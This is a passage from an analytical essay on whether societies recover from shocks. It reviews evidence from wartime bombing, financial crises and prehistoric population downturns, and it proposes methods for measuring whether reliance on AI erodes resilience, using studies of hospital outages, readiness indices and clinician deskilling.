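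By 1960, ρ was about 0. When Davis and Weinstein adjusted for each city's prewar growth rate, ρ was 0.24 in 1960 and about 0 in 1965. Returning refugees probably explain much of the recovery, but not all. The atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, and the city still returned to its prewar trend, though more slowly than other cities. Local reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of its growth between 1947 and 1960. Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered because bombs do not destroy the advantages of a good site, such as a harbour or a plain.

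On that explanation, each city has a single stable state. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years, but they attribute this instead to the benefits that people and firms get from being near one another. This is a reinforcing feedback, and their model has a second equilibrium in which a different layout could have sustained itself. A full recovery therefore does not rule out a threshold, because the shock may not have crossed it.

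The Japanese result also doesn't show whether the country as a whole recovered. If the war had permanently halved every city's population, each city's share would have stayed the same, and the method would have detected no damage.

Vietnam was much poorer than Japan and more heavily bombed, so it was more likely to fall into a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they are too poor to save and invest. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts. The bombers might have favoured places that were already poor, so Miguel and Roland compared districts by their distance from the 17th parallel, the border that foreign powers negotiated in 1954. Districts near it were bombed more for reasons that had little to do with their economies.

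The main estimate is that an average amount of bombing raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, when the typical rate was 41%. The plausible range is from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, but their consumption then grew faster. Miguel and Roland (2023) corrected their data, and the findings were largely unchanged.

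The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *War and Economic Development in Vietnam and Sierra Leone* credits the recovery largely to heavy investment by the central government. Vietnam as a whole may still have lost a great deal. Its income per person in 2005 was $3,256, compared with $8,666 in Thailand, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

Valencia Caicedo and Riaño's *Collateral Damage* found that bombed regions of Laos were still poorer than others, and growing more slowly, almost 50 years after the war. That is what a poverty trap would look like, but unexploded bombs still contaminate the land, so part of the original cause remains. Germany shows that the same kind of shock can have different results under different institutions. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's did, while those in East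 Germany did not follow the same pattern.

### Whole economies after wars and crises

Comparisons between countries can detect national losses that these local studies miss. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, used data on 60 countries since 1870 to estimate how a war affects the country where it is fought. In a war whose casualties, including the wounded and captured, equal 2% of that country's population, its output is nearly 10% below the prewar trend about four years after the war starts. Output is still 5% below trend after eight years and takes about twelve to recover fully. Half of all wars last two years or less, so most of the recovery happens in peacetime.

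In *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) tracked economies from the end of the fighting. In countries where peace lasted at least five years, output rose by about 3.8% over that period compared with countries unaffected by conflict. A typical conflict lowers output by about 7% in its first five years, so these countries regained roughly half of the loss. People returned to work, but investment in buildings and machinery stayed weak.

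Where fighting resumed within five years, output did not recover at all. This resembles the first section's model, in which a second shock does more damage if it arrives before the effects of the first have faded. But a poor recovery may also help restart a war, so renewed fighting may not have been the only obstacle.

Financial crises destroy no buildings, yet their effects can last longer. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. Their sample of 190 countries showed these lasting losses, which they restate in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018):

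| Type of crisis | Lasting loss of output |
|---|---|
| Balance of payments (a shortage of foreign money) | 5% |
| Banking | 10% |
| Both together | 15% |

With newer data, Cerra and Saxena concluded that every type of recession causes a permanent loss of output. Growth returns to its old rate but does not exceed it, so output stays below its earlier trend.

Other economists have questioned parts of this work. Teulings and Zubanov's *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* showed that the standard way of estimating such losses is very sensitive to mistaken assumptions. Yet their own method, applied to 99 countries, also gave a loss of about 10% after a banking crisis, with little sign of recovery. The finding about civil wars is less secure. Balima and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Mueller, who argued that the 2008 paper had measurement problems and greatly understated the damage from civil wars.

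A permanent loss in this sense is much milder than a collapse. An economy that grows by 3% a year and loses 10% of its output will pass its old peak in less than four years, even if it stays 10% below its former path. Four such losses would leave it 34% below that path, but the fourth would take the same share of output as the first. Cerra and Saxena think such losses help explain why poor countries, which have deeper and more frequent recessions, have not caught up with rich ones. The evidence supports the premise that societies fail to repair some harms, but it doesn't suggest a threshold past which they collapse.

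### Thirty thousand years of downturns

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines much longer recoveries. It identifies 154 population downturns in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. Censuses do not exist for most of that time, so the study uses radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. Larger or more active populations tend to leave more remains, so the number of dated remains gives a rough index of human activity. A downturn is a period when the index is clearly below what steady growth would predict.

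The researchers gave each downturn two scores. Resistance measures how well activity held up, and the other score, which they call resilience, measures how much of the loss people had regained by the end:

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) / (b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x) / ((b − x) + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is activity at the start, x is its lowest level and e is activity at the end. If activity falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A return to exactly 100 would give a resilience of 1, and no recovery would give 0.

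Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in resilience, while the type of cause, such as climate or culture, made no significant difference. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns may have taught survivors about their land, strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge and encouraged them to build infrastructure.

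The result fits poorly with the accumulative hypothesis, in which each disturbance makes the next one more dangerous, because experience of earlier disturbances seems to have helped these populations. But recovery was usually slow and incomplete. The median downturn lasted 98 years. In 86% of cases, activity was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, and in only about 40% had it regained at least nine-tenths of that level.

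The way the researchers measured frequency may also have produced part of the apparent benefit of experience. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's length. The third downturn in a region therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 300. Shorter downturns score as more frequent, and they also have less time to become deep.

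Riris and colleagues also left out regions without a significant downturn. A region that stored enough grain to get through every drought without losing population would be among the most resilient in the world and have the fewest downturns, which is the opposite of the pattern they found. The study can therefore compare populations that had downturns often with those that had them less often, but not with those that avoided them altogether.

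If experience does build resilience, it can do so only through harm that people notice, such as a flood or a failed harvest. A technology that prevented every small failure could leave people unprepared for a large one, much as steady grazing made Holling's grasslands less resilient.

### The societies missing from the record

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be counted. Suppose 100 societies suffer a severe shock and 70 recover. If good records exist for 90% of the recoveries but only 30% of the failures, historians will find 63 recoveries and 9 failures. They will put the recovery rate at 88% instead of 70%.

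Gaps in modern statistics could create this bias. Federle and colleagues identified 694 cases in which a war began on a country's soil, but they had figures for both prewar population and consumer prices in only 220. Collapsing governments rarely keep good records, so the missing cases may include some of the worst.

The bias is most severe for a global collapse. If one had permanently ended complex civilisation, no modern historians would exist to record it, so its absence from history is weak evidence of how likely it was. When a single region collapsed and never recovered, people elsewhere could have recorded it. History is therefore better evidence about whether one region can recover while others survive than about whether all regions could recover if they collapsed at once.

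### Whether past collapses are a guide

Kasirzadeh first considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that because the world is now closely connected, a collapse could spread worldwide. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

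The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach almost everywhere, but it counts against her argument. Governments and markets in most countries kept working, and the American survey described earlier found little change in trust between strangers over the five years that included most of the pandemic.

Damage can also weaken as it spreads. In the war study by Federle and colleagues, output fell by nearly 10% in the war zone and by about 2% in a country whose imports from the war zone had been worth 3% of its GDP. Countries that traded little with the war zone and didn't border it were largely unaffected. This pattern may not hold for a cyberattack or a fault in a shared AI model, which could hit many countries directly.

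Places hit by a shock can get help through the same connections that spread harm. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's exports of goods collapsed, but foreign aid and money sent from abroad helped it pay for imports. Vietnam's government could invest in ruined districts partly because others had escaped the worst of the bombing. In Japan, about 80% of the cities in Davis and Weinstein's sample were virtually untouched by bombing.

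In the first section's model, whether fallen regions recover can depend on how many fall together. A fallen region with no remaining stress needs outside support of more than 0.385 to return to the good state. Suppose the world has ten regions, and each intact region can spare 0.2. If three regions fall, the other seven can give each of them about 0.47, and all three recover. If four fall, an equal share is only 0.3, and none recovers. The six intact regions could still restore all four by concentrating their support on a few at a time. Even two intact regions could restore the others one by one, but a single intact region could not.

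With these invented numbers, a permanent global collapse happens only if almost every region falls before any can recover, or if the surviving regions refuse to cooperate. Kasirzadeh's scenario meets both conditions because regional wars follow the blackouts, but close connections alone do not guarantee either.

Even a collapse that reached every region might not be permanent, since people built the first cities and states without help from existing ones. Survivors of a modern collapse would have less coal and oil within easy reach than early industrial societies had, but they would inherit metal, tools and books. Nobody can say with confidence which difference would matter more.

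A stronger reason to expect a modern collapse to be worse is that so few people can now feed themselves. Davis and Weinstein note that farmers made up about 80% of Japan's population in 1798 and 5% in 1998. If a state of farmers collapsed, most of its people would still know how to grow food and live where they could grow it. In a modern city, a long breakdown in transport and electricity could kill far more people, including many of the engineers and doctors the survivors would need. Past collapses are therefore an unreliable guide to how deadly the next one would be. But this argument, like Kasirzadeh's, makes a terrible collapse more plausible without showing that people could never rebuild.

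### What recovery depends on

Shocks can damage the institutions that help a society recover, as well as its buildings and incomes. Federle and colleagues found that media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections declined persistently in countries where wars took place. People rely on these institutions to notice and correct mistakes, so their decline could make the next shock harder to handle. Output still returned to its prewar trend after about twelve years on average, which suggests economies can recover even when some institutions remain weaker.

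The most successful recoveries began with much of the capacity to repair still intact. Some of Japan's cities were untouched, and most residents of the bombed ones had survived and could return. Vietnam's government could direct money and workers to the places that needed them. Kasirzadeh claims that AI would wear away this capacity before the shock arrived. The recoveries of Japan and Vietnam show how much a society can survive when it can still organise repairs, but not what would happen to one that had already lost that ability.

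## How to measure a loss of resilience caused by AI

Japan and Vietnam recovered because people there could still organise repairs. Finding out whether AI is wearing that ability away would require measuring it. Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She considers the objection that the combined effects of many small disruptions may be impossible to track or predict. She replies that this complexity is an advantage, because people who recognise how sectors depend on one another can see what needs watching.

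Her reply explains why monitoring would be useful, but not whether it would work, since researchers haven't yet developed the methods it needs. A better answer is that nobody has to track every harm. A doctor can test a patient's heart on a treadmill without a record of every cigarette the patient has smoked. Similarly, if AI is using up society's resilience, similar shocks should do more damage over time, or the damage should take longer to repair, whichever harms are responsible. Like the treadmill test, this method only measures resilience to shocks up to a certain size, and it can't show whether AI caused the loss.

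### What a measurement has to specify

Researchers first have to choose a system, a shock and one of the three conceptions of resilience, because nobody can measure the resilience of society in general. They also need a baseline, and a comparison that separates the effect of AI from everything else. For example, they might ask whether AI has changed how long a region's emergency departments take to return to normal after losing access to their computer records for a day. They would need figures for normal service and earlier outages, and similar departments without AI to compare against.

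One existing study has most of these elements. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on hospitals with internet scans they had set up to detect ransomware attacks. Using the previous two weeks of scans as each hospital's baseline, they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, while 8% stayed down for more than two days.

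The study did not compare hospitals by their use of AI, and a server that responds is only an indirect sign that patients are getting care. Some hospitals may have treated people on paper while their servers were not responding. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* measured care more directly. After the 2017 attack, admissions at infected English hospitals fell by 6%, and the hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments. A measure of resilience needs to include both how long a disruption lasts, as in the first study, and how severe it is, as in the second.

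### Scoring a country's readiness

In their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, Gandhi and colleagues instead look at conditions before a shock, because there is little record of how societies respond to shocks from advanced AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their work in support of one of its goals, improving institutions' ability to recover from disruption.

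The framework has three categories. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia, using public data on the country's readiness for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks:

| Category | Sample indicators | Findings for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: background conditions that expose a society to harm | Hospital beds; internet use | 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6; 97% of people online |
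| Coping capacity: the means to respond and recover straight after a shock | Medical stockpiles; security specialists | Stockpiles that some researchers consider too small; 1.8 million programmers on the site GitHub, as a rough stand-in for specialists |
| Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures that reduce future harm | Screening of DNA orders; security standards | No legal requirement to screen DNA orders; 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

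Gandhi and colleagues could list things for Australia to improve, but they could not say whether it was resilient enough because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries. For biological threats, they could use the detailed scores in the Global Health Security Index, but they found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. One cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier even though most of the country's government bodies were failing to meet their own security requirements.

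The assessment also covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether Australia was becoming more or less resilient. Repeating it every year would reveal a trend, but not whether AI had caused it. The trial measured readiness for attacks that use AI, not the effect of a country's own reliance on AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions could cover over-reliance and the loss of skills.

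### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. It examines how a company's decisions affect society's ability to withstand failures. Its 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without human approval, whether someone can halt it quickly, and whether the company reports incidents publicly.

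Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where safety fits the company's product strategy, as with security tools and systems for checking an agent's identity. It was weakest where a promise could be costly, as with emergency shutdowns, compensation for people whom agents harm, and firm limits on what the company will release. The documents also promote a shift towards highly autonomous "digital workers", which they count as increasing society's exposure.

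Counting mentions alone would have made the documents look better. More of the relevant excerpts concerned risk thresholds than any other indicator (25 of 142), but the documents do not rule out releasing a model that reaches the critical risk level. They promise only further review and safeguards. Another 15 excerpts concerned correcting errors, but most of these were about repairing computer systems rather than compensating people.

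Public documents show what a company chooses to disclose, which may differ from what it does. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that score well have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does this, a good score is evidence only of good written policies.

### Why readiness is not recovery

COVID-19 showed that a readiness score can fail to predict how a country fares in a crisis. The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues used for Australia, was first published in October 2019, just before the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that scores were not correlated with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died.

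The relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their death rates changed greatly with the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

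Differences in how countries counted deaths may explain part of the early result. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) point out in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that countries with better disease surveillance probably recorded more of their deaths. They cite a later study that avoided this problem by using excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In that study, which also adjusted for the age of each population, countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths.

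Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may mainly have identified countries that were rich and well run.

Stoto and colleagues defend such indices as a way to find gaps. They argue that stockpiles and laboratories are necessary, but that leaders also have to use them well and the public has to trust the response. The indices are therefore worth keeping. However, they cannot show that resilience has stayed the same, because they can record that a hospital has paper forms but not whether anyone could still run a ward with them.

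Scores could also make AI look better than it is. If rich countries adopt AI sooner and recover faster because of their wealth, a simple comparison between countries would make AI appear to speed recovery even if it doesn't.

### Separating AI from other causes

Researchers can isolate AI's effect by comparing early and late adopters before and after the early group starts using it. They calculate how much each group's recovery has changed, then subtract the late adopters' change from the early adopters'. This removes the effects of constant differences between the groups, such as a larger budget, and of changes that affect both equally, such as a national shortage of nurses. The Polish colonoscopy study described earlier had no comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could therefore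 explain the fall in detection.

The comparison is misleading if the two groups were already changing at different rates. *Beyond Code* (2025), which examines the effects of language models on software development, warns that whether people adopt AI may depend on their skill, their motivation or the demands of their work. Similarly, the hospitals that adopt AI first may be those that were already improving fastest, and researchers could mistake that improvement for an effect of AI. Records of several earlier outages would help researchers check whether the groups had been changing at the same rate.

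A failure at one hospital can also strain others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month. Neither department was attacked, but both had more patients, more ambulance arrivals and longer waits. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. These figures may be based on few patients, because the attack was short. If hospitals that use AI failed and sent their patients to nearby hospitals without AI, the hospitals without AI would look less resilient than they were. Researchers could reduce this problem by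 comparing hospitals that are far apart.

A second design uses events that suddenly remove AI, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) and *Beyond Code* both describe Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of the ban's effect on programmers. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the programmers' output, and the less experienced ones did better without ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of resilience, because ChatGPT was only about four months old and people had had little time to forget how to work without it.

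Unlike the ban, which removed one product, an outage seldom removes AI alone. If a cloud provider fails, a hospital may lose its AI, email and patient records together. Hospitals that use AI may also keep more of their other systems in the cloud, so they could recover more slowly even if losing the AI made no difference. To avoid blaming AI for the slower recovery, researchers would need to know every system that failed at each hospital.

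Planned drills solve that problem because the organisers choose what to switch off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

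| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The first phase is essential because, from the last two alone, it would look as if the less experienced doctors had lost skill, when they had only lost the help of the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided performance among either the less experienced or the experienced doctors.

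This is better evidence than the Polish study, in which unaided detection fell by about a fifth, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen as low as about 23% or risen as high as about 31%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect.

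The main weakness of drills is that people know about them. Managers can choose a quiet day and bring in extra staff, and they will stop the exercise if a patient is in danger. The results will then look better than they would in a real failure. Unannounced drills on random dates would be more realistic, and hospitals without AI could run the same drills for comparison.

### When the measures disagree

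Suppose two groups of hospitals go through two similar network outages, and one group adopts AI after the first. In the first outage, both groups' service drops by 30% and takes 10 hours to return to normal. In the second, service at the hospitals using AI drops by only 20% but takes 14 hours to recover, while service at the others drops by 30% and takes 11 hours to recover.

If service falls at once and then recovers in a straight line, the total loss is half the depth multiplied by the duration:

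| Measure | Hospitals that adopted AI | Other hospitals | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 30% → 20% | 30% → 30% | 10 points smaller |
| Time to recover | 10 → 14 hours | 10 → 11 hours | 3 hours longer |
| Total loss (percentage-point hours) | 150 → 140 | 150 → 165 | 25 lower |

If each group normally treats 100 patients an hour, one percentage-point hour represents one patient whose treatment the outage delays or prevents. The hospitals with AI took three hours longer to recover than the others, but the outage delayed or prevented treatment for 25 fewer of their patients.

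The AI-using hospitals have become less resilient as measured by recovery time, the engineering measure, but more resilient as measured by total loss. Their longer recovery matters most if another shock follows soon, because twelve hours after the outage begins they are still about 3% below normal, while the other hospitals have fully recovered. For stroke patients, who need treatment quickly, the AI-using hospitals' smaller drop at the worst moment may matter more.

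Researchers cannot tell from these figures whether ecological resilience has risen or fallen, because every hospital recovered from both outages. The smaller drop might mean that the hospitals could now survive a larger outage, or only that they have a backup that would run out during one. To judge adaptive resilience, researchers would have to check whether the hospitals changed how they work after the second outage and whether those changes kept essential care going during the next one.

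Researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the results, or they may pick the one that supports their view of AI. They should also test how much their result depends on the comparison group. The figure of three hours assumes that without AI both groups would have slowed by one hour. If the AI-using hospitals would have recovered in eight hours without AI, then AI added six hours.

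### Records worth starting now

Some of this evidence will be impossible to collect later. As AI spreads, fewer organisations without it will remain for comparison, and nobody can go back to measure how well people worked before they had it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for baselines, monitoring and incident reports. It also includes a survey in which 409 people in 57 countries gave their views on how prepared their countries are for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but these results don't measure how well services recover.

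The most useful records to start keeping would be:

- **Hourly service levels** in hospitals, payment systems and power networks, including during small faults. These should count patients treated or payments completed as well as servers running. They would also let researchers test slow recovery as a warning sign.
- **Adoption dates** for AI in each organisation and task, with the name of the supplier and the method staff would use if the AI failed.
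- **Outage reports** that give the cause, size and length of each failure and list everything else that stopped working. Several leading AI developers have already committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office, which could supply part of this.
- **Repair times**, from the discovery of a fault to the installation of a fix, and the number of known faults still waiting.
- **Results of regular drills without AI**, including those that go badly, from organisations that use it and from similar ones that do not.
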